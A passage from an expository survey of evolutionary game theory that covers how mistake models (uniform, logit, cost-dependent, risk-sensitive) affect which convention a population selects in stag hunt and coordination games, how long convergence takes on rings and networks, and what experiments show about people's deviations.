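In the first row, a tenth of the rate and the square of the rate are both 0.01, so the village behaves the same way under either assumption. The two assumptions give different rates only as mistakes become rarer. Bergin and Lipman point out that Young's result still holds if the rates in different states stay in a fixed proportion, because the resistances don't change. The result can be overturned only if the rates approach zero at different speeds. But a real village has one set of mistake rates, not a sequence approaching zero, and at 10 and 1 per cent this village would hunt stag in most years under either assumption.

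If the rate under stag is ε^a, stag wins in this village when 4a > 7, or a > 1.75. In a large town a must exceed 2, because a third of the hunters must experiment to end the stag convention and two thirds to end the hare convention. Rates can also produce any division of time between the two conventions. For example, if the rate under stag is about 0.87 × ε^1.75, the village ends up spending half its years on each.

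Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers any finite process of this kind that meets three conditions: mistakes let the process get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities change continuously with the mistake rates, and the chance of leaving a state depends only on the mistake rate in that state. Under these conditions, every stationary distribution of the mistake-free process is the limit of the long-run distribution for some choice of vanishing mistake rates. Mistakes alone therefore don't rule out any of these stationary distributions, and selecting among them requires assumptions about how mistake rates vary across states.

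Bergin and Lipman argued that equal mistake rates need as much justification as any others, and that the theory needed a model of why mistakes happen. They thought people might experiment less when payoffs are high or when they have a lot of experience, and might miscalculate more in complicated situations, but they did not argue that any particular rates are realistic.

### Are costly mistakes rarer?

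van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, supplied such a model. Their players have a trembling hand, which they can steady with effort. Each player chooses a mistake rate by weighing the effort against the payoff that a mistake would lose. For one convenient effort function, ε − ln ε, the chosen rate is

ε = δ / (δ + loss),

where δ measures how much players mind the effort. At δ = 0.01, a player makes a mistake about 1 per cent of the time if it costs 1, and about 0.5 per cent of the time if it costs 2. As δ shrinks, both rates go to zero but their ratio approaches two, so the resistances stay as they were.

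In the stag hunt, a hunter who deviates alone from the hare convention loses twice as much as one who deviates alone from the stag convention. Mistakes are therefore rarer under the hare convention, the opposite of the assumption that selected the stag convention. In every symmetric coordination game with two actions, a player loses more by deviating alone from the risk dominant equilibrium than from the other, so mistakes are rarer under the risk dominant equilibrium.

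The dispute is partly about psychology. The village that kept hunting stag experimented less because its hunters were doing well, whereas van Damme and Weibull's players take more care because they have more to lose. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that their result comes from this attention to losses, not from the cost of control. Yang and Wu's learners, who experiment when dissatisfied, do end up hunting stag. The Hong Kong students who played the contract game deviated more often when their best reply paid little, but in that game a low payoff also means little to lose, so the observation fits both views.

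When the two roles have different payoffs, van Damme and Weibull need further conditions. Suppose convention A gives the row player 5 and the column player 1, convention B gives each of them 2, and a mismatch gives them nothing. A is risk dominant, since 5 × 1 is greater than 2 × 2. But a column player loses only 1 by leaving A, while any other mistake means a loss of at least 2. If column players leave A by mistake with probability ε, and all other mistakes are rarer than ε^2.5, B is selected when samples are large. To rule this out, van Damme and Weibull require that the mistake rates people choose, for different losses and in different roles, stay within a constant multiple of one another. They construct an effort function that violates this condition, under which B is selected along some sequences of shrinking δ even though A is risk dominant.

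The outcome can also depend on whether one role makes mistakes more often than the other. Suppose couples choose between the opera (payoffs of 2 for her and 1 for him) and the football (1 for her and 2 for him), and only the men ever make mistakes. Two thirds of the men in a woman's sample must go to the football before she gives up the opera, but only a third must go to the opera before she gives up the football. Rare mistakes therefore select the opera, which is the convention preferred by the women, who never make mistakes.

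### Symmetric noise

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, asked which kinds of mistake preserve the result for symmetric games with two actions. In this model people revise their choices one at a time. If x is the amount by which stag is expected to do better than hare, a hunter chooses stag over hare with odds of

exp(β × g(x)),

where g never falls as x rises, and a larger β makes mistakes rarer. Blume's condition is that g(−x) = −g(x). The probability of a mistake may depend on what it costs, but not on which of the two actions is the mistaken one. Uniform mistakes satisfy the condition, with g equal to 1 or −1 according to which action is better.

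If a share p of a large village hunts stag, the advantage of stag is 3p − 2, which rises evenly from −2 when everyone hunts hare to 1 when everyone hunts stag. Blume shows that the long-run odds of all stags against all hares depend on the sum of g over this range. The positive and negative values between −1 and 1 cancel, leaving the stretch from −2 to −1, where hare is better. The long-run odds therefore favour all hares, whatever the exact form of g. In any other symmetric game with two actions, the part that does not cancel likewise favours the risk dominant action.

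Blume also proved the converse, that if g violates the condition, the other convention is selected in some coordination game. The village that experimented at rate ε² under the stag convention violates the condition, because the chance of a mistake there depended on which action the hunter was abandoning.

### Logit choice

The most widely used alternative to uniform mistakes is logit choice, which Blume brought into economics in 1993. A player whose action i has an expected payoff of πᵢ chooses it with probability

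exp(βπᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βπⱼ).

At β = 0 the player picks at random, and as β grows the player gets closer to always choosing a best reply. This rule also satisfies Blume's condition, with g(x) = x. At β = 3, a hunter mistakenly chooses hare 4.7 per cent of the time when everyone else hunts stag, and mistakenly chooses stag 0.25 per cent of the time when everyone else hunts hare.

If we write ε for exp(−β), a mistake that loses a payoff of c has a probability of roughly ε^c, so its resistance is c. Unlike in van Damme and Weibull's model, the probabilities of mistakes that lose different payoffs go to zero at different rates, which is what Bergin and Lipman warned about. In the stag hunt, this difference favours hare.

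For potential games, logit choice gives the whole long-run distribution in one formula, without any trees. These games have a function P, the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes action. For two stag hunters, we can set P to 2 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ. If one hunter switches away from the hare convention, that hunter's payoff and P both fall by 2. Switching away from the stag convention lowers both by 1.

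Suppose chance picks one player at a time to revise, and let x and y be two states that differ only in player i's action. The probability of moving from x to y is proportional to exp(βπᵢ(y)), and the probability of moving back is proportional to exp(βπᵢ(x)). The constant is the same in both directions, because player i faces the same options either way. Now try long-run probabilities proportional to exp(βP). The flow from x to y is then proportional to

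exp(β[P(x) + πᵢ(y)]),

and the flow from y to x to

exp(β[P(y) + πᵢ(x)]).

These are equal, because P(x) − P(y) = πᵢ(x) − πᵢ(y) by the definition of a potential. If the flows between every pair of states balance, another round leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So the stationary distribution is

μ(x) = exp(βP(x)) / Σ exp(βP(y)), summing over all states y.

For the two hunters at β = 3, this gives the following.

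| State | Potential | Weight | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | 2 | e⁶ ≈ 403 | 94.8% |
| Both hunt stag | 1 | e³ ≈ 20 | 4.7% |
| They differ (two states) | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5% |

As β grows, the share of time the process spends in the states with the highest potential approaches one. In any symmetric coordination game with two actions, we can set the potential of each equilibrium to the amount a player loses by being the only one to deviate from it. This loss is larger at the risk dominant equilibrium, so the process spends almost all its time there when β is large.

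The argument extends to people who deal only with their neighbours on a network, if each person's payoff is the sum of what they get from each neighbour. The potential is then a sum over all links, where each link adds 2 if both neighbours hunt hare, 1 if both hunt stag, and 0 otherwise. Since no link can add more than 2, everyone hunting hare has the highest potential on any network.

### Fewer mistakes or cheaper ones?

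With three or more actions, uniform mistakes and logit choice can select different conventions. Hwang and Rey-Bellet compare how likely a path between conventions is under each rule. Under uniform mistakes, the path with the fewest mistakes is the most likely, but under logit choice, a longer path can be more likely than a shorter one if its mistakes lose less payoff.

In their example of three operating systems, both rules select Windows under the payoffs used earlier. The following payoffs, chosen for illustration, lead the two rules to different outcomes.

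| | Other: Windows | Other: OSX | Other: Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windows** | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| **OSX** | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| **Linux** | −1 | 1 | 11 |

This game has the marginal bandwagon property, so in a large population the easiest way to leave each convention is for people to make the same mistake one after another. The first person to deviate loses the most, and the loss falls linearly to zero as others follow, so the average loss is half the first person's loss.

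| Easiest exit | Share who must deviate | First person's loss | Average loss | Resistance under logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows → OSX | 50.0% | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| OSX → Linux | 36.8% | 7 | 3.5 | 1.29 |
| Linux → Windows | 47.6% | 10 | 5 | 2.38 |

The three exits again form a loop, so the convention that is hardest to leave is selected. This is Windows under uniform mistakes. Under logit choice it is Linux because, although slightly fewer people have to abandon Linux than Windows, each of them gives up more payoff.

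### Networks and mixed populations

Peski's *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics* (2010) gives a condition that covers both rules without counting mistakes or adding up losses. Compare two states of the same population, where everyone who hunts stag in the first state hunts hare in the second. The process is asymmetric towards hare if a switch to stag in the first state is never easier than the corresponding switch to hare in the second. Peski proved that the state where everyone hunts hare is then stochastically stable.

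The stag hunt satisfies this condition under uniform mistakes. For example, if two of a hunter's three neighbours hunt stag, stag is a best reply, so the hunter can switch to it without making a mistake. In the second state, at least those two neighbours hunt hare. Hare is a best reply whenever at least a third of the neighbours hunt it, so the hunter can also switch to hare without making a mistake. The same comparison works for any number of neighbours, so the shape of the network doesn't matter.

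Under Peski's theorem, hare is not always the only stochastically stable convention. Suppose two hunters meet only each other. Under uniform mistakes, a single mistake can move them from either convention to the other, so both conventions are stochastically stable. Under logit choice only hare is, as the table of potentials shows. Peski gives a further condition on networks that guarantees a single stochastically stable convention.

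People in a real population probably don't all choose in the same way. In *Building Stable Conventions*, Newton proves that rules which are asymmetric towards the same action can be freely combined without losing that asymmetry. One person may alternate between two such rules, different people may follow different ones, and they may revise together or separately. This works because, when several rules are in use, a switch is as easy as it is under the rule that makes it easiest. The rule that makes a switch to stag easiest makes the corresponding switch to hare at least as easy, so the combination is asymmetric too.

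The theorem makes a prediction only if all the rules favor the same convention. Newton also considers people who care about each other's payoffs. In the stag hunt, such people favor stag, while selfish hunters favor hare. If one hunter abandons the stag convention, the total payoff falls from 8 to 3, but if one hunter abandons the hare convention, it falls only from 4 to 3. Stag is therefore risk dominant for a hunter who counts both payoffs equally. The theorem makes no prediction for a population that contains both selfish hunters and these altruists.

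### Attitudes to risk

Two papers from 2026 change how players evaluate uncertain payoffs and keep the rest of the model. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the expected payoff with

(1/θ) × log(average of exp(θ × payoff)),

where θ is the player's attitude to risk (they use a different letter). A positive θ gives extra weight to good outcomes and describes someone who likes risk. A negative θ gives extra weight to bad outcomes. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

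In a single large population whose members share the same θ, they find that the process selects the payoff dominant equilibrium if θ is above a threshold, and otherwise the equilibrium whose action has the better worst case, when these are different equilibria. By their formulas, the threshold for the stag hunt is about 0.28 under uniform mistakes and 0.42 under logit choice. At θ = 0.28, a hunter values an even chance of 4 or 0 at 2.54 instead of 2, the same as an even chance of 3 or 2, so a fairly mild taste for risk is enough to make the village hunt stag.

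If one equilibrium is both payoff dominant and safer, the process selects it whatever the players' attitude to risk. An example is a stag hunt in which a lone stag hunter gets 1, and a hare hunter gets 0 if the other player hunts stag and 2 if the other player hunts hare.

A population with mixed attitudes to risk may not settle on either convention. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, study 100 people who play the usual stag hunt under uniform mistakes. Thirty like risk (θ = 2) and hunt stag if more than about 2 per cent of the population does. The other seventy dislike it (θ = −0.5) and hunt stag only if more than about 88 per cent does. If the thirty hunt stag and the seventy hunt hare, nobody wants to switch. The fewest mistakes needed to move between this split and each convention are as follows.

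| | Into the split | Out of the split |
|---|---|---|
| All hunt hare | 3 | 28 |
| All hunt stag | 13 | 58 |

The split is easy to enter and hard to leave, and it is the only stochastically stable state. The stag hunters earn 1.2 on average and the hare hunters 2.3. The overall average is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 everyone would get if all hunted hare and less than half of what they would get if all hunted stag. In large populations with these two attitudes, the split is stochastically stable whenever people who like risk make up between about 4 and 76 per cent of the population.

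Persuading a few people to take more risks can therefore backfire. If everyone starts with θ = 0 and some people's θ is raised to 2, nothing changes in the long run until those people make up about 4 per cent of the population. Between that share and a third, the population splits and the average payoff is below 2. Everyone ends up hunting stag only when the share is more than a third. Raising θ further for the same few people is no substitute for raising it for more people.

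### Which results survive?

In symmetric games with two actions, rare mistakes select the risk dominant convention as long as people maximise their expected payoffs and the chance of a mistake depends only on how much payoff the person expects to lose by making it. This result fails if people experiment less when they are doing well, if they like risk enough, or if they care enough about others.

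For larger games, we have to check case by case whether the result depends on how people make mistakes. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that logit choice still selects the Nash bargaining solution in the demand game, although the long-run division becomes more egalitarian if people also deviate intentionally. In the contract game, different assumptions about mistakes lead to four different solutions.

Joint ownership still wins in the marriage example under logit choice, but the side that gains from the change now starts it. When women own everything, a quarter of the women in a man's sample must propose joint ownership before he agrees, and each of them risks 5, so the resistance is 1.25. Five eighths of the men in a woman's sample must propose it before she agrees, but each of them risks only 1, so the resistance is 0.625. The second resistance is lower, so the men start the change, even though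 nobody in the model deviates on purpose.

Under uniform mistakes, adding the useless action of beating a drum was enough to select stag. It has much less effect under logit choice, where the first drummer in a village of hare hunters loses 3 in payoff. In a large village, the lowest-resistance path out of the hare convention begins with about 8 per cent of the hunters drumming and continues with about 14 per cent choosing stag. Its resistance is about 0.26, compared with 0.17 for leaving the stag convention, so hare is again selected.

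All these predictions assume that mistakes become rare in every state of the population. Ille objects in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* that people have little reason to avoid a mistake that barely lowers their payoff, so mistakes may stay common near the point where two actions are equally good. If the two conventions are about equally hard to leave, the population can stay near a mixture of both actions and never form a convention.

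## How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability predicts where a population spends its time over an endless history. This prediction is useful in practice only if a population that starts in a different convention reaches the selected one reasonably soon.

Suppose that leaving a convention takes r mistakes in the same period, so that the chance of leaving is p = c × ε^r, where c is a constant. The chance that the population is still there after t periods is (1 − p)ᵗ, and the average wait is

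1/p = (1/c) × (1/ε)^r.

The village of ten hunters who all observe one another leaves the stag convention when at least four of them experiment in the same year. The average wait for this is 78 years at ε = 0.1, about 500,000 years at ε = 0.01 and nearly 5 billion years at ε = 0.001. Once mistakes are rare, making them ten times rarer multiplies the wait by about 10,000.

Population size matters even more, because r is a fixed share of it. The table gives the average wait to leave the stag convention at ε = 0.05.

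| Hunters | Mistakes needed in one year | Average wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 970 |
| 20 | 7 | 29,000 |
| 50 | 17 | 6.5 billion |
| 100 | 34 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

With a hundred hunters, the chance of 34 simultaneous mistakes is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ a year. Even if they revised their choices every second, they would wait 250 billion years on average for that to happen, about 18 times the age of the universe. The hare convention would last about 10⁴² times longer, which is why it is the long-run prediction. But in practice, a village of a hundred that starts out hunting stag will keep doing so.

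If the population is growing, it may never switch conventions. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports a result, obtained with Ady Pauzner, that even very slow growth can make the first convention permanent. Suppose a village of ten hunts stag and doubles in size every century. It has about a 10 per cent chance of switching to hare in the first century, 0.3 per cent in the second and almost none after that. The chance that it ever switches is therefore about one in ten.

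In adaptive play, the number of mistakes needed to overturn a convention depends on the sample size rather than the population size, so the wait can be much shorter. This requires everyone to draw on a common record of recent play. If people remember only their own encounters, a few mistakes affect only the people who experienced them.

### Classes in a simulated society

Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young simulated such a population in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001). Pairs of people play the demand game, each demanding 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the pie. Everyone has a visible tag, say blue or green, which has no effect on payoffs. Each person remembers how opponents with each tag behaved in their recent encounters, and usually chooses a best reply.

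Equal division is favoured because it takes more mistakes to upset. When blues get 70 and greens 30, a blue will lower his demand to 50 once two sevenths of the greens in memory have asked for 50. When everyone gets 50, a person will lower his demand to 30 only once 40 per cent of the other group in memory have asked for 70. If people remember twenty encounters, it takes six mistakes to upset the unequal split and eight to upset the equal one.

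In the simulations, however, populations sometimes drifted into a regime where one tag regularly got the larger share, and stayed there for a very long time. Suppose greens normally ask for 30, and their mistakes are always demands for 50. At a mistake rate of 5 per cent, a given blue remembers six or more of these mistakes, enough to make it ask for 50 itself, only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Even then, greens have no reason to ask for more than 30 until 60 per cent of the blues they remember have asked for 50. For the regime to end, many blues would have to lower their demands at around the same time, which becomes less likely as memories get longer and groups get larger.

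In 2011, Poza, Santos, Galán and López-Paredes studied a version of the model in which people bargain only with neighbours on a grid. They found all the lasting regimes of the original model and some new ones, in which communities with the same tag settled into different regimes. History therefore still influenced the outcome of this game when people dealt only with neighbours.

### Neighbours on a ring

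Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that in games with two actions, the risk dominant convention can emerge quickly when people meet only those nearby, whereas history determines play for a long time in large populations where anyone may meet anyone.

Suppose the hunters live around a ring and each hunts only with their two immediate neighbours. Hunting hare is the best reply if at least one of them hunts hare. If everyone hunts stag and two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to keep hunting hare, and the hunters next to them switch too.

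| Year | Part of the ring |
|---|---|
| 0 | S S S S H H S S S S |
| 1 | S S S H H H H S S S |
| 2 | S S H H H H H H S S |

Once an adjacent pair starts hunting hare, the practice spreads round a ring of a hundred people in 49 years without further mistakes. At ε = 0.05, the chance that some adjacent pair starts this spread is about 21 per cent a year. On a larger ring, the spread begins in many places at once. A rough calculation that counts only starts by adjacent pairs, and ignores mistakes in the other direction, gives about thirty years for nine tenths of the ring to be hunting hare, whether it has a thousand people or a million.

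The hare convention is as hard to leave as before. Any two adjacent hare hunters can start the spread again, so at least half the ring must switch to stag at the same time.

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) surveys the extensions. If people on a ring each have k neighbours on each side and do not all revise at once, k adjacent mistakes are enough to start the spread of the risk dominant action. The wait therefore grows no faster than (1/ε)^k, whatever the size of the ring. With one neighbour on each side, a single mistake is enough, because a neighbour may copy it before the hunter who made it changes back.

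The ring also partly answers Bergin and Lipman's objection. Suppose people make mistakes with probability ε² under the stag convention and ε under the hare convention. In the village of ten, this difference was enough to make stag the long-run convention. On a large ring, leaving the stag convention still takes only one or two of these rarer mistakes, while the number needed to leave the hare convention grows with the size of the ring. Weidenholzer credits this argument to In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Ákos Valentinyi.

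Conventions do not spread quickly on every network. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, describe work by Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi in which tight local clusters speed up the spread of a convention and long-distance links slow it down. The opposite is true of diseases, because one contact can be enough to infect someone. A person adopts a new convention only when enough of their contacts have, and contacts in a cluster reinforce one another.

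### Radius and coradius

Ellison later devised a test that both identifies the long-run convention and limits the wait to reach it. The test uses two numbers, the radius and the coradius. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the mistake-free process is certain to end up there. The radius, R, is the least resistance of any path from the convention out of its basin. The coradius, CR, measures how hard the convention is to reach. Each other state has a path to the convention with the least resistance, and CR is the largest of these least resistances.

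If R is greater than CR, then

- the convention is the only one that is stochastically stable;
- the average wait to reach it, from any starting point, grows no faster than (1/ε)^CR.

The first part follows from the same exchange of arrows as the result for half-dominant actions. Let K be the convention and take any tree rooted at another recurrent class, J. Replacing the arrow out of K (resistance at least R) with an arrow from J to K (resistance at most CR) gives a tree rooted at K with lower total resistance, so J cannot have the lowest stochastic potential.

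For the second part, every state has a path to K with resistance at most CR. Since the number of states is finite, we can choose a number of rounds T and a positive constant c such that, for small ε, the process reaches K from any state within T rounds with probability at least c × ε^CR. The average wait is therefore at most T/(c × ε^CR).

A stay in K's basin lasts on the order of (1/ε)^R periods, and an absence lasts at most on the order of (1/ε)^CR. When R exceeds CR, the share of time spent elsewhere therefore vanishes as ε goes to zero. Norman's *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (2003) uses such times to extend the test to mistakes whose probability depends on the current state.

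In the village of a hundred, the hare convention has a radius of 67 and a coradius of 34. On a ring of a hundred people with one neighbour on each side, its radius is 50 and its coradius at most 2. The test selects hare in both cases, but the upper limit on the wait is much lower on the ring.

### Small steps

The coradius can greatly overstate the wait if the population can settle in intermediate states on the way from one convention to another. Suppose the move takes six mistakes. If they must all happen together, the wait at ε = 0.05 is about 1/ε⁶, or 64 million periods.

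Now suppose there are two conventions in between, and each step forward or back takes two mistakes, with a probability of ε². The first step takes 400 periods on average. After that, the population is as likely to move back as forward, so reaching the next convention for the first time takes another 800 periods and the last step takes 1,200, for a total of 2,400. Ellison compares this to a mouse evolving into a bat, which would take far longer if no creature with less than a full wing could survive.

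To allow for such steps, Ellison subtracts the radius of every recurrent class that a path passes through on the way. This gives the modified coradius, which is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 in the example. The subtraction makes sense because the population eventually leaves an intermediate class, so only how likely it is to go forward when it leaves matters. Both parts of the theorem still hold with the modified coradius in place of CR.

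The modified test can succeed where the simpler one fails. In the client and builder example, contract A has a radius of 3/13, or 0.231 of a sample. Its coradius, the resistance of the path from B to A through C, is 0.310, which is larger, so the simpler test fails. Subtracting C's radius of 1/11 from the coradius leaves 0.219, which is less than 0.231, so the modified test selects A, as the tree method did.

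But if contract C is worth 30 to clients instead of 20, no contract passes even the modified test, although the trees select B. *A 'Dual'-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* explains why the test does not always work and gives a condition that identifies the stochastically stable classes exactly.

Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, apply the idea to plants that trade carbon for nutrients with fungi in their roots. An evolutionary reconstruction of about 3,000 seed plant species indicates that direct switches between full partnership and none are rare. In their model, too, plants are far more likely to switch through intermediate states in which only some of them take part.

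### Reluctance and agreement

People's reluctance to change can make a population change sooner. In *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, Norman (2007) assumes that people lose some payoff when they switch actions, so they switch only if they would gain more than they lose. Near the point where two actions are equally good, nobody gains enough to switch, and the population can stay there.

Suppose a hunter in the village of a hundred loses 0.5 by switching. Stag hunters then switch to hare only when fewer than 50 people hunt stag, and hare hunters switch to stag only when more than 83 do. Between those numbers, everyone stays put. For the village to leave the stag convention, 17 hunters must experiment in the same year instead of 34, because after that further mistakes can accumulate one at a time without being undone. At ε = 0.05, 17 mistakes in the same year happen about once in 100,000 years,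 still a long wait but far shorter than 8 × 10¹⁸ years.

Norman proves that, in a class of games that includes pure coordination games, switching costs never make the wait grow faster as mistakes become rarer, and costs above a small threshold make it grow more slowly. The proof assumes that the costs don't make mistakes much rarer. But inertia can also delay the moment when a new behaviour takes off, as it does in the model that *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* fits to a group experiment. Inertia slows people who would otherwise follow a change, but in Norman's model it also stops those who have already changed from going back.

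Newton shortens the wait by letting people deviate together. Under uniform mistakes, hunters leave the hare convention only after repeatedly hunting stag by mistake, usually coming home with nothing. If two hunters agree to hunt stag together, each gets 4, but only 2 if both hunt hare. A hunter who went back to hares while the other still hunted stag would get only 3, so both have good reason to hunt stag together again. Newton treats such agreements as rare, but more likely than mistakes that leave people worse off.

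This changes which equilibrium is selected as well as how quickly play reaches it. In two-player games, Newton's criterion ranks equilibria by efficiency first and uses risk dominance only to decide between those that remain, so the hunters end up hunting stag.

### When mistakes are not so rare

Kreindler and Young showed that selection can be fast even if everyone observes the whole population, provided that mistakes are reasonably common and people respond gradually to what others do. Their model uses logit choice. The table compares the chance of choosing hare under logit choice and under uniform mistakes, with both set so that a hunter whose neighbours all hunt stag chooses hare 5 per cent of the time.

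| Share already hunting hare | Logit choice | Uniform mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% | 5% |
| 12% | 13% | 5% |
| 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 30% | 43% | 5% |
| 50% | 81% | 95% |

Hare hunting stalls at about 5 per cent under uniform mistakes, but under logit choice it keeps spreading until nearly everyone hunts hare. Each deviation reduces the payoff lost by the next, so hunters always choose hare with a probability slightly above its current share. Solving Kreindler and Young's equation for this case gives about 17 revisions per person before 99 per cent have switched. If people revise once a year on average, the switch takes about 17 years, almost regardless of population size.

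In the stag hunt, a large village switches from stag to hare quickly if a hunter surrounded by stag hunters chooses hare more than about 4.3 per cent of the time. At 4 per cent, just below this threshold, the village stalls with about 9 per cent hunting hare, and the wait for hare to take over grows exponentially with the population. Kreindler and Young prove that if players surrounded by the other convention choose the risk dominant action more than about 12 per cent of the time, selection is fast however small that action's advantage.

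A population can behave in the same way when deviations come from lasting differences in taste instead of mistakes, because the members with the strongest preference for hare switch first and make hare more attractive to the rest.

In *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* (2014), Kreindler and Young extended the analysis to networks of any shape. If people make mistakes at least 5 per cent of the time and the new action is worth at least 150 per cent more than the old one, the new action becomes widespread in fewer than 80 revision periods on average. Because this advantage is very large, the result does not imply that every modest improvement will spread quickly.

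Small samples can speed up the shift to hare hunting even without a gradual response. If each hunter sees only two others, hare is the best reply when at least one of them hunts hare. When a share x of a large village hunts hare, the chance of seeing at least one hare hunter is 1 − (1 − x)² = 2x − x², which is more than x for any share between zero and one. Hare hunting therefore grows from any such share even if nobody makes further mistakes.

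### Which limit comes first?

Young's theory fixes the population size and lets mistakes become rare, but one could instead fix the mistake rate and let the population grow. Chance fluctuations then average out, and the population follows the expected path from wherever it starts. A very large village that starts out hunting stag continues to do so under uniform mistakes at 5 per cent, but switches to hare within a few decades under logit choice with the same initial mistake rate.

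A result for rare mistakes can therefore be very misleading when applied at a realistic mistake rate. Under logit choice, the time a village of N hunters takes to leave the stag convention grows like exp(βN/6) as β becomes large. With a hundred hunters and β set to give an initial mistake rate of 5 per cent, this expression is about 10²¹, but the actual time is about 17 years.

Fudenberg, Imhof and Ellison (2019), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, first let the population grow large. They call convergence to a set of states fast if the expected time to reach it stays bounded as the population grows, while the expected time to leave it does not. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, keep the mistake rate at its actual value. They predict the outcome with the highest long-run probability at that rate, and separately calculate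 how long the population is likely to stay near each convention on the way.

### Can a prediction ignore history?

Sandholm compared three kinds of model that predict the same convention regardless of the starting point, and concluded that the prediction is credible only when interaction is local. In the standard model with uniform mistakes, it is not credible because the time needed to reach the predicted convention grows exponentially with the population.

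In the third kind of model, people send each other one of two signals before they play. The signals have no meaning at first, and players who ignore them may drift from one to the other. If one signal falls out of use, a hunter can start sending it and hunt stag only with partners who send it too. This "secret handshake" lets a few people coordinate on the stag without losing anything when they meet others, so it spreads. But in a large population both signals are nearly always in use, and the wait for one to disappear roughly doubles with every extra person. Sandholm therefore thought that precedent may decide which convention prevails where people interact widely.

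Kreindler and Young's results are the most direct reply, since they obtain fast selection without local interaction. Their results require that people deviate often enough and either respond gradually or see small samples. The standard model that Sandholm criticised is still slow, because uniform mistakes at the same rate leave a large village stuck when everyone sees the whole population.

The results for local interaction are also less definite than the ring suggests. Sandholm describes a variant of a model by Sanjeev Goyal and Maarten Janssen in which people can give up a small amount of payoff to be able to use both conventions, like speakers of two languages. If that amount is small enough, the payoff dominant convention wins instead. With three or more actions and no half-dominant one, a ring and a fully mixed population may select different conventions.

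In models that Weidenholzer reviews, people can also choose where to live. They leave places where others hunt hare and gather where others hunt stag, so the payoff-dominant convention prevails. If some people cannot move, the two conventions can coexist.

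## What do experiments and field data show?

Young's theory makes three claims, and the evidence differs for each. The first is that people mostly choose best replies but occasionally deviate. The second is that conventions last a long time and then give way quickly. The third is that, over the long run, an observer will usually see the convention with the lowest stochastic potential.

### Do people choose best replies?

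In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had 240 students in Hong Kong play coordination games in twelve sessions of twenty people, each lasting 200 rounds. In every round, each student chose one of two symbols, a or b, and earned more if more of the others chose the same one. The students belonged to two groups that preferred different symbols. In one game, eleven students earned 57 points if everyone chose a and 43 if everyone chose b, while the other nine earned 33 and 67.

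Overall, 7.6 per cent of choices were not best replies to the previous round. This rate ranged from 5.7 to 10.8 per cent across the three games and fell as the sessions went on. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96 per cent of choices were best replies when people played a similar game on a network without knowing its shape or what the others earned.

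The design of these experiments probably raised the figures. Lim and Neary's students had only ten seconds for most choices and saw only the previous round's results, which Lim and Neary acknowledge made a myopic best reply more likely. Also, once a group has settled on a convention, someone who repeats their last choice or copies the majority makes the same choice as someone who works out a best reply.

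*Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) gives an example of how even a few deviations can change what a whole group does. Twenty people sit in a ring, and each interacts with the two nearest people on either side. People who prefer red alternate with people who prefer blue. Everyone earns 1 for each neighbour who chooses the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own favourite.

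If the bonus is 1 and everyone starts with their favourite, nobody has a reason to change, because each person matches two neighbours and earns 3 but would earn only 2 by switching. But if two people who prefer blue and sit two places apart choose red by mistake, the next person who prefers blue on either side has three red neighbours. That person would now earn 3 from red and only 2 from blue. The change spreads round the ring until everyone chooses red. If the bonus is 3, the same two mistakes have no lasting effect, because blue still earns that person 4.

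Mäs and Helbing tested predictions of this kind in two experiments, where 96 per cent of choices were again best replies. A model that left out mistakes failed to predict what the groups ended up doing. Adding random mistakes greatly improved the predictions, and the model with mistakes also correctly predicted when those mistakes would matter.

### What are the mistakes like?

Deviations in Lim and Neary's experiment came in runs. A student who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of the time after playing a best reply. In exit surveys, some students said they had deviated to show the others they were unhappy with the current convention, which Young's myopic players would never do.

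Runs can also arise if some people deviate more than others. Suppose one person in ten deviates at random half the time and everyone else always chooses a best reply. The overall deviation rate is then 5 per cent, but it is 50 per cent after a deviation and 2.6 per cent after a best reply. These rates are close to what Lim and Neary observed. Mäs and Nax found differences between individuals, but little sign that deviations clustered in time.

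Mäs and Nax found that people deviate from the best reply less often when they have more to lose. Lim and Neary's experiment seems to contradict this. They concluded that deviations depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the deviation, and they rejected logit choice, under which both should matter.

That rejection is less decisive than it looks. Within one group, whenever another person switches from b to a, the payoff from a rises and the payoff from b falls in a fixed proportion. As long as a remains the best reply, researchers can't observe one payoff changing without the other. The effect of the best reply's payoff was also clear only in the third game and was close to zero in the other two.

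Comparing the groups suggests that losses did matter. The table covers the convention each game eventually settled on. Each loss is what a student would lose by being the only one to deviate from that convention, and the rates cover all rounds in which the convention's symbol was everyone's best reply.

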